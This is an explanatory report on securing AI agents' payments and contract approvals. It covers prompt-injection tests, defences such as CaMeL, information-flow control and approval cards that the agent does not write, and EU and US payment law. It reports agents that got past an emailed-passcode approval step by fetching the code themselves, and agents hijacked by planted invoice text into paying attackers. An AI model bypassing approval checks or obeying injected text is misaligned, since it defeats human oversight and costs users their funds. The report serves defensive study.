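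The invoices exceeded the daily cap, and nobody had told the agent about the cap or how to change it. Most models responded by fetching the passcode themselves. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never did this; it paid what the cap allowed and reported the remaining invoices to the user.

*Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives a figure of nine in ten, but that figure comes from an experiment in which nobody tricked the agents. Five models transferred money to an attacker, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek models, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash in a single run. The GPT and Claude models and the newer Gemini largely resisted.

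The counts are also imprecise, because a model is among the nine if it raised the cap in just one of 20 runs. A model that raises the cap 5% of the time has a 36% chance of not raising it in any of 20 runs, so the drop from nine to seven may be due to chance. There is some sign of a real effect, though. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 raised the cap less often when the attacker wrote to them, because they recognised the email as a likely injection and deferred to the user.

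The third experiment was only partly adaptive. Breckenridge and colleagues revised the attacker's emails to find a version that worked on as many models as possible, but did not tailor them to each model, and the attacker could not see how the agent responded. An attacker who knew which model a firm used might do better.

The passcode was supposed to show that a person had agreed, but it arrived in a mailbox the agent could read. It was therefore not strictly out-of-band, and an agent needed no special skill to get past it. After the researchers reported this, Circle added a warning to its documentation that users should not give an agent unrestricted access to their email and should enter the code themselves.

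### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke all depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack. Another approach is to assume that attackers may fool a model and limit what they gain by it. The best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent's work between two language models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023.

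*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a design in which a planning model turns the user's request into a short program and a quarantined model reads the outside text. The quarantined model has no tools and cannot change the program. For the invoice, the program might find the supplier's latest bill, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and pay 4,200 euros to that account. An instruction hidden in the bill cannot add a second payment, because the planning model never reads the bill.

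The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL deals with this. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks those records against a policy and allows or denies the call. A firm could, for example, deny any payment to an account number that came from an email.

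This is a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s for tracking how data moves through a computer system. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe how it works for agents. Each piece of data has a label, either T for trusted or U for untrusted, and anything derived from both becomes U. The decision to call a tool also has a label, which depends on what the model had read when it made the decision. The software permits a call only if:

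ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every detail i

Here ℓ is the label of the decision, ℓᵢ is the label of a detail such as the account, and each π is the least trusted label the policy accepts for that decision or detail. The symbol ⊑ means "at least as trusted as". If the policy requires T for the account and the account number came from an emailed invoice, the payment fails the check. A second set of labels tracks secrecy, so the agent can send data only to people who may read it.

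The guarantee is that a call runs without approval only if it satisfies the policy. Extra attempts do not help the attacker, because no wording changes a label from U to T. But the guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are right and the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. For example, a firm whose policy accepts account numbers from invoices will still pay a forged invoice.

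### What the restrictions cost

Estimates of how much these defences reduce task completion vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports a modest reduction for FIDES, a related system it introduced. Kolluri and colleagues put the reduction for such systems at up to 30% on the same benchmark.

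The loss depends mainly on whether the agent has to act on what it reads. An agent can post a comment on a web page without trusting anything on the page, but it usually has to use information from an invoice to pay it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model choose to read untrusted text, but everything the model decides afterwards counts as untrusted.

The problem is worse for agents that work through a screen, because a screenshot mixes the program's buttons with text from strangers. Seip and colleagues tested a version of CaMeL for such agents on 65 tasks, each containing an injection. With one model, attacks succeeded on 46.2% of the tasks when the agent was unprotected and on none when it used CaMeL. But the unprotected agent completed 95.4% of the users' tasks, while the agent with CaMeL completed only 18.5%.

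No attack succeeded against their own system either, and it completed 86.2% of the tasks. It blocks attacks by checking untrusted values against an independent source. One part of the system, which never sees the untrusted value, uses the user's instructions, a contact book or a trusted website to work out what the value should be. Ordinary software then compares the two. An attacker can make the check fail but cannot choose a value that passes.

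Even this system did much worse than an unprotected agent on tasks without attacks, completing 30.6% of one set compared with 58.3%. It also used 7.5 times as many tokens. In some tasks, it had nothing to check against. For example, if a user asks for a laptop that meets a certain condition, the seller's description is often the only information on whether one does.

### Why designers still ask a person

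When a call violates the policy, the system can refuse it or ask someone to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons overstated the drawbacks of information-flow control by assuming that it always refuses. Those comparisons let undefended agents carry out every step but never let protected agents ask for approval. Most real agents already ask before important actions, so Kolluri and colleagues measured how often each design would need to ask.

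With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks without asking a question. FIDES completed 50.1% without asking, and a new version by Kolluri and colleagues, which gives the planning model information about the policies, completed 59.1%. The restrictions reduce questions considerably, but many tasks still need at least one.

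The remaining questions tend to be hard. They arise when an action, such as a payment to a new account number, depends on untrusted text. The software can establish where the number came from, but not whether the supplier sent it. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that information-flow control does not prevent a model's own mistakes. An agent that misunderstands an honest request may pay the wrong supplier without breaking any policy.

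Their system also lets the user approve a piece of text instead of each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once and let the agent carry out all ten. This spares the user nine questions but is risky for payments, because the agent treats everything in the email as trusted, including any account number the user overlooked.

Kolluri and colleagues report no successful attacks in their AgentDojo tests, but this result depends partly on their assumption that a person would catch and stop every harmful action that needed approval. They acknowledge that people may approve by reflex. An attacker cannot stop the system from asking for approval, but might still influence what the person reads in the request. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval display to future work, and suggest that it show where each piece of data came from.

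## The argument for a display the agent does not write

The case for an independent card, whose text comes from the tool call and not from the agent, has six premises:

1. An attacker may hijack the agent.
2. A hijacked agent's description of its own action is unreliable.
3. Software outside the agent can compute a description from the tool call.
4. The approver decides from that description.
5. Only the approved action can run.
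6. The system asks about every action that matters.

If these premises hold, even an attacker with full control of the agent cannot carry out a consequential action until the approver has accepted an accurate description of it. This conclusion is limited, because an approver can accept an accurate description of a theft. Each premise is also open to an objection that narrows the conclusion further.

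### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The adaptive tests leave little doubt that an attacker can hijack an agent. The main objection is that the best models now resist most injections, so the extra software may soon be unnecessary. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between five low-cost models. Agents built on them were asked to delete a note, while text planted in the list of notes called for a second deletion. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made the second deletion in 240 runs, but the other four models made it in 479 of 960. The researchers used only four fixed versions of the planted text, so even a perfect score is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who adapts. An independent card can also expose mistakes an agent makes when nobody is attacking.

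Researchers have shown that approval text written by an agent can misdescribe the action it is supposed to explain. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, a design for agents that operate a web browser, give a short formal account of the problem. An action a has true details θ(a), such as the payee and the amount. The approver sees a description, σ, and accepts it if it seems to fit their intention, I. In an ordinary confirmation,

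σ = f(ℓ, m)

where ℓ is a label taken from the web page and m is text from the model. An attacker can influence both, and θ(a) does not appear in the formula at all, so the description can look right whatever the action is. The proposed replacement is

σ = g(θ(a), I)

which depends only on the true details and on what the user typed.

The agent's description is usually accurate and often contains information the tool call lacks, which is the best objection to discarding it. A payment call gives an account and an amount, but rarely the reason for the payment. Kodathala and colleagues therefore keep the agent's explanation on the card, in a closed box that the approver can open. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, quote the user's original instruction word for word, which is a safer source of context. This reminds the manager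 of the 12-month term without relying on the agent.

### Two meanings of "out of band"

The term "out of band" covers two separate things: where the approver answers and who wrote the text the approver reads. When the agent writes the card shown on the approver's phone, only the place where the approver answers is independent of the agent.

Designers of login systems encountered this difference before anyone used language-model agents. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021), a standard for login and consent, distinguishes a "consumption device", where the user deals with an application, from an "authentication device", where the user consents. The standard therefore specifies where the user answers, and the OpenID working group on mobile phones had already discussed the wording in 2016. A draft from that year, *Added text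 to section 7 of authentication draft* (Connotte, 2016), defined a short message that would appear on both devices so that the user could match them. The application requesting the approval would supply the text.

Later that year, a participant in the group objected in *OP generated binding_message* (2016) that the more the application controls on the authentication device, the more easily a dishonest application can confuse users. The participant thought it would be simpler for the identity provider, the service that checks who the user is, to write the message. They also considered putting transaction details in the message an abuse, since its only purpose was to link the two screens.

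Kodathala and colleagues note that developers now use the OpenID standard to approve agents' actions, and that the details shown on the phone come from the application making the request. The text may be reliable if the application copies those details from the tool call, but if it forwards a sentence from the agent, the manager is reading a card the agent wrote.

An independent text does not require a second device. Irshad and colleagues show their card in the browser's own frame, outside the web page, where the page cannot alter it. They call the card out-of-band even though the agent runs on the same machine.

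| Form of approval | Who writes the text | Whether the agent can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the agent's chat | The agent | Yes |
| Agent-written card on a phone | The agent | No |
| Independent card in the browser's frame | Browser software, from the pending action | Only if an attacker also controls the browser or the computer |
| Independent card on a phone | The gateway, from the tool call | Only if an attacker also controls the phone or the gateway |

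### "What you see is what you sign"

Even before agents existed, a display could differ from what a person was authorising. A digital signature is calculated from a private key and the bits of a file. The signer sees only an image that software makes from those bits, so faulty or malicious software can show one thing while the key signs another. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder Peter Landrock and its technology chief Torben Pedersen coined "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. They meant that the text on the screen must be authentic, and that a user must be able to sign only a document that nobody has tampered with.

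Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, consider the phrase "intrinsically wrong", because what a signer sees is only one possible representation of the bits. They also point out that it leaves out the other party, who later opens the same file on different equipment. Their definition covers both:

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

Here doc is the file, F_S is everything the signer's system does to display it, F_V is the equivalent for the person who checks the signature, and ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The condition must hold no matter when or on what equipment anyone opens the file. The two displays need not look alike. A faxed order is still valid even if the copy is less sharp than the original, as long as it is complete and unambiguous. In the invoice example, the manager's card and the bank's payment order can look different, but they must name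 the same account and the same amount.

This condition is hard to meet on an ordinary computer. In *Robust WYSIWYS*, Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue that digital signing on such machines is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to establish that nothing has interfered with them. Banks and makers of hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptocurrency keys, responded by moving the display to a trusted component. Transaction details reach its screen without passing through the computer's ordinary software.

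A reliable display helps only if the person knows that it is the real one. Security engineers call the solution a trusted path. The glossary of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for secure computers, defines it as a way for a person to communicate directly with the parts of a system that enforce security. Only the person or those parts can start it, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. An independent card needs a trusted path as well as accurate text, because the manager must know that the gateway sent the card and the gateway must verify that the manager answered it.

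### Consent integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applied both ideas to agents and named the resulting property consent integrity. A system has it if every consequential action meets four conditions:

- Trusted software computes what the approver sees from the action itself, and does not rely on the agent's account of it.
- The display includes every fact about the action that matters for security, even if the agent has disguised it.
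- The approver sees the display and answers it over a channel where the agent can neither write nor respond.
- No other action can run on the strength of that approval.

Weng identifies two ways in which agents are harder to secure than banking. The first is that the program that would normally describe the agent's action is the one under attack, whereas a hardware wallet has a separate chip that decides what appears on the screen, even though the attacker may control the computer. The second is that a bank transfer is easy to describe once software has decoded it, but Weng mainly considers coding agents, whose actions are commands to a computer. A command may run a script, which may start another program, and no software can work out the effect of every possible command.

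This is the main objection to the premise that outside software can compute a description. Weng responds by weakening the second condition. The software must display every relevant fact that it can reliably extract. If it cannot classify something, it must mark it as "uninspectable" or high-risk and may not present the action as safe. The aim is to prevent "silent approval bypasses", in which a dangerous action runs without the software displaying the danger or issuing a warning.

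A prototype fell short of this. Weng ran it on 1,330 published examples of how people can misuse ordinary programs, and it let 10.0% through without a warning. All the examples it missed used programs on its list of trusted tools. The prototype also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable, mostly because the program was not on the list. A longer list would mean fewer needless warnings but more missed attacks. The prototype contained neither the trusted path nor the software that would force every action through the check, so these figures concern only the quality of the descriptions.

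Payments should be much easier than arbitrary commands. A firm's agent may have only a handful of payment tools, each with a few known fields, and a developer can specify in advance what each field means. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, tools come with such specifications. The gateway rejects any field it does not recognise and always asks the approver about tools without a specification.

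### What an approval has to guarantee

Kodathala and colleagues start from the claim that an approval step works like the second factor in a bank login. They accept this only under two conditions. Somebody who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must apply to exactly the action that runs. The latter resembles the European payment rule that links an approval to an amount and a payee. They then break the two conditions down into seven properties:

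| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | Nothing under the agent's control can read, forge, answer, alter or reuse an approval |
| Effect binding | The approver's signature covers the exact action that runs |
| Freshness and single use | An approval expires, and allows at most one execution |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted software computes the whole card from the call, except for one box labelled as the agent's explanation, and different calls never produce the same card |
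| Non-repudiation | Anyone with the approver's public key can check that the approver's device signed |
| Scope integrity | A standing permission covers only what the approver accepted, within fixed limits |
| Flood resistance | The agent cannot obtain approval by sending a large number of requests |

Whether a confirmation is independent depends on what the particular agent can read or operate, including its chat with the user, the computer it runs on and any passwords stored there. The emailed passcodes in the wallet experiment failed because the agents could open the mailbox. A key on the agent's own computer also fails, however strong its encryption.

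The list extends consent integrity. Weng asks that an approved action match the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues also want it to run only once and to leave a record that an outsider can check. They do not claim to have invented the parts. Microsoft and others had already published designs that tie a single-use approval to a digest of the action.

### The invoice payment, step by step

Suppose that the agent has read the attacker's text and is about to pay 4,200 euros into the wrong account. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, the payment would proceed as follows:

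1. **The fixed description.** The agent sends the gateway the payment call and, if it likes, an explanation. The gateway turns the call into a standard description, Δ. This lists the tool, the kind of effect ("pay"), the account, the amount, the user, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the explanation.
2. **The digest.** The gateway computes h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)). JCS writes the description in one standard form, so the same content always produces the same text, and SHA-256 is the function that turns this text into the digest.
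3. **The decision to ask.** The gateway's policy can allow the call, refuse it or ask for approval. It asks about first-time payees, among other things, and the firm has never paid this account. The gateway stores Δ and gives the agent nothing but a reference number.
4. **The card.** The manager opens the approval page on a phone. The page comes directly from the gateway and shows the amount, the account and a note that the payee is new.
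5. **The signature.** The manager approves with a passkey, a private key that stays on the phone and that the manager unlocks, for example with a fingerprint. The key signs a value computed from h, the reference number and a random number that the gateway uses only once. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
6. **The execution.** The agent repeats its request with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored Δ. If the agent now submits different details, the digests do not match and nothing runs.

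The note about the new payee may be the most useful line on the card. A manager who cannot judge the account number may still know that the firm has paid the supplier before, and would ask why the account is new. The note would also appear if the attacker had forged the whole invoice. It is less useful when the firm has never paid the supplier. The same note appears when a supplier really has changed banks, so the manager still has to call the supplier.

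The steps add only a few milliseconds of computing time, so the main demand is on the manager's attention. They also rest on three assumptions, which Kodathala and colleagues state because their proofs depend on them. The first is that the manager decides from the computed part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation. The second is that only the manager can register the first passkey. The third is that the approval page shows the card that belongs to the value the phone is signing. A passkey signs that value without displaying it, which makes a phone weaker than a hardware wallet in this respect. The manager therefore has to trust the gateway and its page instead of the agent.

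### What an accurate card can leave out

Even an approver who reads the card carefully may not be able to tell from the action alone what is wrong with it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Planted text leads the agent to copy individual invoice lines into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable. The user would have to know how the agent made the file to see that sending it breaks the original instruction.

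To see what would help, the researchers had 80 volunteers each use one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the display contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The same, plus the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The exact details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
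| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

People shown the exact details of the call, which are the core of any independent card, still approved more than four in ten unsafe requests. Adding context reduced that rate further. Only 20 people used each display, so the gap between the last two rows may be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than a manager would see at work.

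Hossain and colleagues call the statement of the consequence "a new point of trust". Theirs comes from a monitor that records which data went into each file. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When it misses a violation, the approver may read a confident statement that leaves it out.

Software can also compare the call with the user's instruction. The card by Irshad and colleagues displays a warning if the instruction did not mention the payee or the amount. Managers seldom type account numbers, so this warning would appear for the real supplier's account as well as the attacker's. For invoices, comparing the call with the firm's payment records seems more useful.

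### Changes between approval and execution

A digest guarantees that the approved call is the one that runs, but the same call can have different effects at different times. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* (2026) introduces the term "stale consent" for this. A call may refer to something that changes after the approval, such as a nickname for a recipient, a default setting or a link to a file. If the manager approves a payment to "the supplier's main account" and somebody then changes the account listed under that name, the call and its digest stay the same but the money goes to a different account. The paper proposes a trial run of the action before approval, so that the user can consent to its effect.

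For payments, the simplest protection is to put the actual account number in the call. Kodathala and colleagues similarly replace file paths and web addresses with a full standard form before computing the digest. A browser agent is harder to bind to an approval because the web page can change while the user is reading the card. Irshad and colleagues therefore check the outgoing request again at the last moment and stop it if the payee or amount has changed. This suits payments but covers too little for a contract. If the contract's term changed from 12 to 36 months after approval, a check of only the payee and amount would not detect it.

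### Actions that run without a question

An approval step protects only against actions that trigger it, and many systems never request approval. Yao and colleagues studied agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Both the tool and the application that runs the agent can ask the user for confirmation, but each often relies on the other to do so. Of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits, 32 had no approval step by default.

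The researchers then paired the 25 applications in that group with a sample of tools that can delete data, send messages, move money or do similar damage. In 60.7% of the pairs, a dangerous call would run without anyone's approval. The figure fell to 47.5% when they included seven commercial products. Both figures are for default settings, which a careful developer can change.

One remedy is to ask about every tool that its developer has not marked as safe. The same researchers estimate that this would reduce the unprotected share from 60.7% to 5.4%. But the applications would also ask about 82.6% of the tools that looked dangerous but were not, up from 32.5%. *How Agents Ask for Permission* warns that people who face too many questions often grant more access than they should. The premises that the system asks about everything important and that the approver reads what it asks therefore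 conflict.

A firm can ease the conflict by asking only about unusual payments. The default policy of Kodathala and colleagues also counts small actions together, so the gateway asks again after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, whatever the user has approved before. But a gateway can only ask about calls that pass through it. If the agent can also operate a browser in which the manager is logged in to the bank, it may be able to pay without the gateway. An agent with an email account could accept a renewal in an ordinary message, which the policy may treat as harmless.

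### The contract renewal

An independent card works well for a payment because an account and an amount describe most of it. The renewal is harder to display. If the supplier's website has a form with a field for the term, the tool call contains "36 months" and the card shows it. But suppliers often send a document to sign, and the call may then contain only the supplier's name and a reference to the file. A card computed from that call would be accurate, but it would show almost nothing about what the user is agreeing to.

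The gateway can at least prevent anyone from replacing the contract's text after the manager approves it, by storing the file and including its digest in the description. This does not protect terms that the contract incorporates by reference, such as conditions on the supplier's website, unless the gateway stores those too. The manager also cannot learn the contract's length, price or notice period from a digest.

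The card could include the whole text, but few people would read a long contract on a phone with an "approve" button below it. A renewal of 5,000 words takes about 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Kodathala and colleagues shorten long values and let the approver expand them, which would technically meet the requirement to show everything but would not ensure that the approver reads it. Older work on signatures has the same gap. *What You See is What Gets Signed* describes a system for signing arbitrary contracts that places a signature only on a document the signer can see, but it does not ensure that the signer has read the document.

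Even displaying the full text accurately is difficult. Josang and Alfayyadh's method works directly only for plain text, and more elaborate formatting needs a specially defined layout language. Scheibelhofer's *What You See Is What You Sign* addresses trustworthy display of XML, a format that labels each part of a document. If suppliers sent contracts in such a format, with labelled fields for the term and the price, a gateway could copy those fields to the card, but it would still have to check that no later clause changed their meaning.

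A summary would be short enough for a phone, but if the agent writes it, the manager is again relying on a card the agent wrote. A second language model that the agent cannot control would be more independent, but it would have to read the supplier's document, and text in the document could influence it too. It might also overlook an important clause. In either case, a label saying "summary by separate software" could make the manager trust the summary more than is justified.

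Because this is a renewal, ordinary software could compare the new contract with last year's and show only the changes, without a language model. A change from 12 to 36 months would stand out. This works well if the supplier has altered a few lines, but if the supplier has redrafted the whole contract, nearly everything counts as a change and the manager has to read it all.

When none of this works, Weng's rule for actions that software cannot classify is a reasonable fallback. The card would show the supplier and the file, with a notice that the gateway cannot describe the terms and an instruction to read the document before approving. Weng states that consent integrity concerns whether a display is faithful and does not ensure that people understand what they see. The manager can often decide on a payment from the card, but the manager or a lawyer has to decide on a long contract beforehand,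 and the card can only confirm that the agent is about to sign the document they read.

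## What payment and contract law ask of a confirmation

If the manager taps "approve" and the money then goes to a stranger, or the supplier insists on 36 months, the firm, its bank and the supplier may all rely on the record of that approval as evidence. A bank in the European Union usually has to show the payer the recipient and the amount, but a firm that accepts a business contract mostly has to find out for itself what the contract contains. Legislators wrote nearly all of these rules before language models could act, so it is often uncertain how they apply to agents.

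### Dynamic linking

European law already requires something close to independent confirmation for many payments. Under PSD2, the EU's 2015 directive on payment services, a bank must normally apply strong customer authentication when a customer starts an electronic payment. This means the customer must provide at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered phone. For remote payments, the bank must also tie the proof to the particular payment, a requirement called dynamic linking.

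The details are in Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*. It has four main requirements:

- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and that payee.
- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the original amount and payee.
- Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

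The bank must also protect what the payer sees from tampering throughout the process. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) do not require a particular technology and mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible codes. *Usage of SMS for dynamic linking*, a question to the European Banking Authority, describes an arrangement in which the bank texts the amount, the payee and the code to the payer's phone. An agent that can read those texts could supply the code itself, much as agents fetched emailed passcodes in the wallet experiment.

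In the invoice example, the bank's app would show the manager the payee and the 4,200 euros even if the firm had no gateway of its own. If the agent changed the account after the manager approved the payment, the code would no longer work. But the attacker changed it before the approval, so the code correctly links the manager's approval to the attacker's account. Dynamic linking doesn't cover the reason for the payment or whether the firm has paid this account before.

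Since October 2025, another EU rule has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the name on the account and warn the payer if they differ. This check would catch a stranger's account entered under the supplier's name, but perhaps not an account the attacker had opened under a very similar name.

A bank may skip strong authentication for payees on the customer's list of trusted beneficiaries, for a series of equal payments to the same payee, and for some remote payments of up to 30 euros. Firms that use dedicated corporate payment systems may also be exempt if the regulator accepts the security of those systems. The customer must authenticate to add a payee to the trusted list, so that is when to check the payee's account.

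A single code can also cover a batch of payments, and then depends on the total and the payees. A manager who approves 40 invoices together could easily overlook one wrong account, because the total would be right.

### The new EU regulation

The EU is replacing PSD2 with a new directive, PSD3, and a Payment Services Regulation that will apply directly in every member state. According to Matheson's *PSD3 and PSR published* (2026), the Council of the European Union published the final compromise texts on 23 April 2026. The law firm Clifford Chance, in *Impact of PSD3* (2026), expected the texts to be formally adopted that spring and the regulation to apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in the first half of 2028. The rules on checking payees' names apply after 27 months. Until the new rules apply, banks remain under PSD2 and the 2018 regulation.

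Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes stricter duties to monitor transactions, including instant transfers in real time, and a link between monitoring failures and refunds. These duties could matter a good deal for hijacked agents, because a first payment to an unknown account may look unusual to the bank even after a customer has approved it. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal would also refund consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. That rule would not help in the invoice case, because the attacker posed as a supplier and the victim is a firm.

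PSD2 and the 2018 regulation do not mention AI agents. They cover payers, who are people or organisations, and licensed companies that start payments for them. A company whose agent starts payments from accounts at other banks might need such a licence, but an agent that operates the customer's own banking app fits neither category neatly. In the US, most regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents in consumer payments by January 2026, according to *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks.

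### Who bears the loss

Under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If a customer denies having consented, the bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. That record is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss if a card or login was lost or stolen, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

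These protections do not apply to authorised payments. On the usual reading, a payer who approves a payment because a fraudster lied about it has still consented. The bank may also rely on the account number in the order. If it pays that account, it has carried out the order correctly and only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers from unauthorised transfers. Regulation E defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days usually loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and a consumer who leaves fraud on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose more.

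The definition has an exception. If the consumer gave someone the "access device" for the account, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. According to CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, access devices include cards, PINs and other means of starting a transfer. Under the official commentary, the exception applies even when the person exceeds the authority the consumer gave, but a transfer is unauthorised if the person obtained the access device by fraud or robbery.

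| What happened to a consumer | EU, under PSD2 | US, under Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen login | The bank bears all but 50 euros, unless the consumer was grossly negligent | The bank bears all but $50, if the consumer reports it in time |
| The consumer approved a payment to an attacker on an accurate display | The consumer normally bears the loss | The consumer normally bears the loss |
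| A hijacked agent paid with a login the consumer had given it | Unsettled: the consumer did not approve this payment, but sharing the login may be gross negligence | Unsettled: the exception for people given access may apply |

The American exception is hard to apply to an agent because it concerns a "person" who received access from the consumer, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A court could treat the agent as the consumer's tool and the transfer as the consumer's own, or it could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received access. In either case the consumer would probably bear the loss. A court could also decide that the attacker started the transfer without having received access from the consumer, which would leave the loss with the bank.

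Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on American banks, notes that neither courts nor regulators have decided yet whether an agent counts as someone with authorised access. The Consumer Bankers Association writes, with appropriate caution, that the usual limit on liability "may not apply when agents are involved", a reading that would benefit its members. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

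The office manager has less protection than a consumer. Regulation E does not cover business accounts. For most business transfers, American states use Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer usually bears the loss from an order that nobody at the firm authorised. The firm can avoid the loss by proving that the fraudster did not get in through its staff or systems, but this would be hard when the firm's own AI agent sent the order. PSD2 covers firms, but lets banks and business customers contract out of its rules on proof and on sharing losses.

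So if the manager approves the 4,200-euro payment on an accurate card, the firm will probably bear the loss in both Europe and the United States. It can still sue the attacker, if it can find them, and perhaps the company that supplied the agent.

### The banks' warning and their new terms

In September 2026 a group of banks warned that shopping agents could increase fraud, scams and breaches of privacy. Ofonagoro (2026) counts six banks in *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*. They included NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB and Capital One, according to a summary of a Reuters report in 金融界's *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险* (2026). The banks found that consumers were interested in agents but did not know whether they were protected when something went wrong, or whom to ask for help. The banks wanted disclosure when an agent is involved in a transaction and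 more transparency about how agents reach decisions.

They also worried that an agent might steer its user towards a less protected way to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association similarly says that card networks voluntarily offer more protection than US federal law requires, including zero liability for unauthorised transactions, while newer cryptocurrency-based systems may not. An agent that picks the cheapest method can therefore change its user's rights without changing the payee or the amount, and an approval card that shows only those two details would not show the change.

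Banks have a stake in this because agents that look for better interest rates could move deposits elsewhere. By autumn, several had restricted agents or made customers bear the risk. Citi does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its platforms, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for their payments, and believes a human should approve money leaving an account.

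The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) treats transactions by anyone a customer has appointed to use an account as authorised, even if the customer did not want them, unless the law forbids this. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) extends similar treatment to software. From 24 November, the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

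Colliander reports that the new terms also hold customers responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. Customers have to revoke an agent's access in time, keep proof that they did so, and show it if the bank asks. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, wondered what would happen if a customer could prove that the agent had received the order to stop but carried on. JPMorgan Chase, Citi, PNC and Citizens have told customers similar things. Citi's terms apply even if somebody hacks the tool, but they don't cover the bank's own agents.

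These terms are only the banks' position. Consumers cannot sign away the protections of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and the terms at both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan apply only as far as the law allows. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (December 2026) reported that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses onto customers. For now, a careful user should assume that the bank will treat an agent's payments as the user's own.

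### Records that do not settle a dispute

More detailed records may not resolve these cases. Aashis Luitel gives an example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from the user's account, the payment service has one of the charge, and the agent's provider has one of the instruction not to buy. All three may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. Often the agent uses a login permission that the user granted weeks earlier, and the retailer can't see that the user ruled out buying for this task.

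Luitel wants records that link the user, the agent, the task and its limits to the final transaction, and a check before every action. Some payment systems, including Google's Agent Payments Protocol, have begun to build parts of this. US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The bill would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. It does not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

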